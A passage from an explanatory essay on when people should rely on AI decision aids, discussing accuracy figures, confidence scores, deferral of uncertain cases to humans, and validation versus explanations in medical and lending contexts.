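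People don't always rely on an AI even when its track record is reason enough to. Cohen's students read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they got only about half the puzzles right after seeing its answers. If the AI did about as well on these puzzles as it had in the past, they could have done much better by accepting all its answers. But nobody had told them how poorly they did without it, and an AI's track record is of limited use to people who don't know how accurate they are themselves.

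The doctor also can't tell from a single accuracy figure which cases to handle without the software. She needs separate figures for common and rare conditions, and reliable figures for rare conditions are hard to get. Suppose a hospital tests the software on 20 rare cases and it gets 11 right, or 55%. With the margin of error, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%, so it might be better than the doctor at these cases. If it also got 55% right on 200 rare cases, the range would shrink to between 48% and 62%, and she could safely handle them herself. A small hospital might take years to collect that many.

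A confidence score is specific to the case. Like a local explanation, it usually comes with the answer, which is too late to help someone decide whether to consult the AI. But a system could show its confidence first and let a doctor decide whether to see the diagnosis. In Cau and Spano's experiment, high confidence made people rely on the AI more and think less hard, yet they ranked the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy as the least important information on the screen, below the loan details and the explanations.

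The evidence that confidence scores improve decisions is less clear. Cau and Spano cite a study of income predictions in which people trusted the AI more when its confidence score was high, but seeing the scores did not make them more accurate. Cohen and her colleagues found that, on visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read written rationales, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. On law school questions, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, no better than people who saw only the AI's answer and far below those who read rationales.

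A system can also use its confidence to decide when to leave a case to a person, as the AI did when it delegated photographs. Cohen and her colleagues applied a rule to visual puzzle answers they already had. The rule used the AI's answer when its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers, and slightly more of its mistakes would have gone uncorrected. Because the rule was applied afterwards, nobody in the study worked under it.

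When an AI abstains from doubtful cases, people don't have to judge their own ability, which they do badly. They also don't see unreliable answers that they might find hard to ignore. Fügener and colleagues tested whether abstaining still works in poor conditions by blurring the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. In another simulation, accuracy was about nine points higher when the AI passed the cases it was unsure about to people than when it worked alone.

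The main danger is a system that is confident and wrong, since it will decide the case itself instead of passing it to a person. Mozannar and colleagues give further reasons to leave the decision with people. The law may not allow a machine to make it. Conditions may change after training, and a doctor may know something about the patient that is not in the data. She might also be less accurate than usual when the ward is full, so a rule based on her average performance would send her too many cases.

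Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that AI should stop recommending answers and instead present evidence for and against the options a person is considering. For the doctor's scan, the software might list what suggests cancer and what suggests an old scar, and leave the conclusion to her. She would have no recommendation to defer to, but she would need time to weigh the evidence, and the software could still mislead her by leaving something out. In the closest test among studies of written explanations, Spitzer's radiologists did not clearly benefit from a comparison of several possible diagnoses, although they also saw the AI's own diagnosis, which Miller would have withheld.

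### Tested accuracy or explanation

Some critics think the demand for explanations distracts from the need for better testing. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. London argued that requiring AI to be explainable at the expense of accuracy could harm patients. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion based on the weaknesses of current explanation methods. They advised against requiring explanations from medical AI and recommended thorough validation, which means testing a system on patients other than those whose data it was trained on.

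Validation is well suited to deciding whether to consult an AI because it produces evidence before the software is used on patients. A hospital can repeat it with its own scanners and patients. It also measures how often the software is right, which is what the doctor wants to know. Most experiments on explanations give little reason to think a heat map would tell her more.

But average accuracy is little help in deciding whether to consult AI about an unusual case. Suppose a developer tests the X-ray software on 10,000 scans, of which 12 come from patients with only one lung. If the software got all 12 wrong instead of all 12 right, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.12 percentage points. A doctor with such a patient would learn almost nothing from an overall accuracy of 90%, and 12 scans are too few to reliably estimate the software's accuracy for patients with one lung.

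She may not need an explanation, though. She can see from the patient's history that the software was barely tested on people like him, and decide not to use it for this scan, an option the EU's AI Act requires overseers to have. An explanation is more useful when she knows something unusual about a patient but can't tell whether it affects the software's answer.

Chan's borrower is one such case. The AI's high-risk label might be right for most people with a two-year gap in employment, and even a separate accuracy figure for that group would not show that this borrower spent the gap training. The loan officer knows about the training, and a faithful explanation would tell her whether the AI applied the label because of the gap.

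The loan officer could still be wrong to override the AI. People who have just finished a course might default as often as people who lost their jobs, and an officer who looks for special circumstances can find them in almost any file. The bank can also test her judgement by recording the loans that officers approve against the AI's advice, along with their reasons, and checking how many are repaid.
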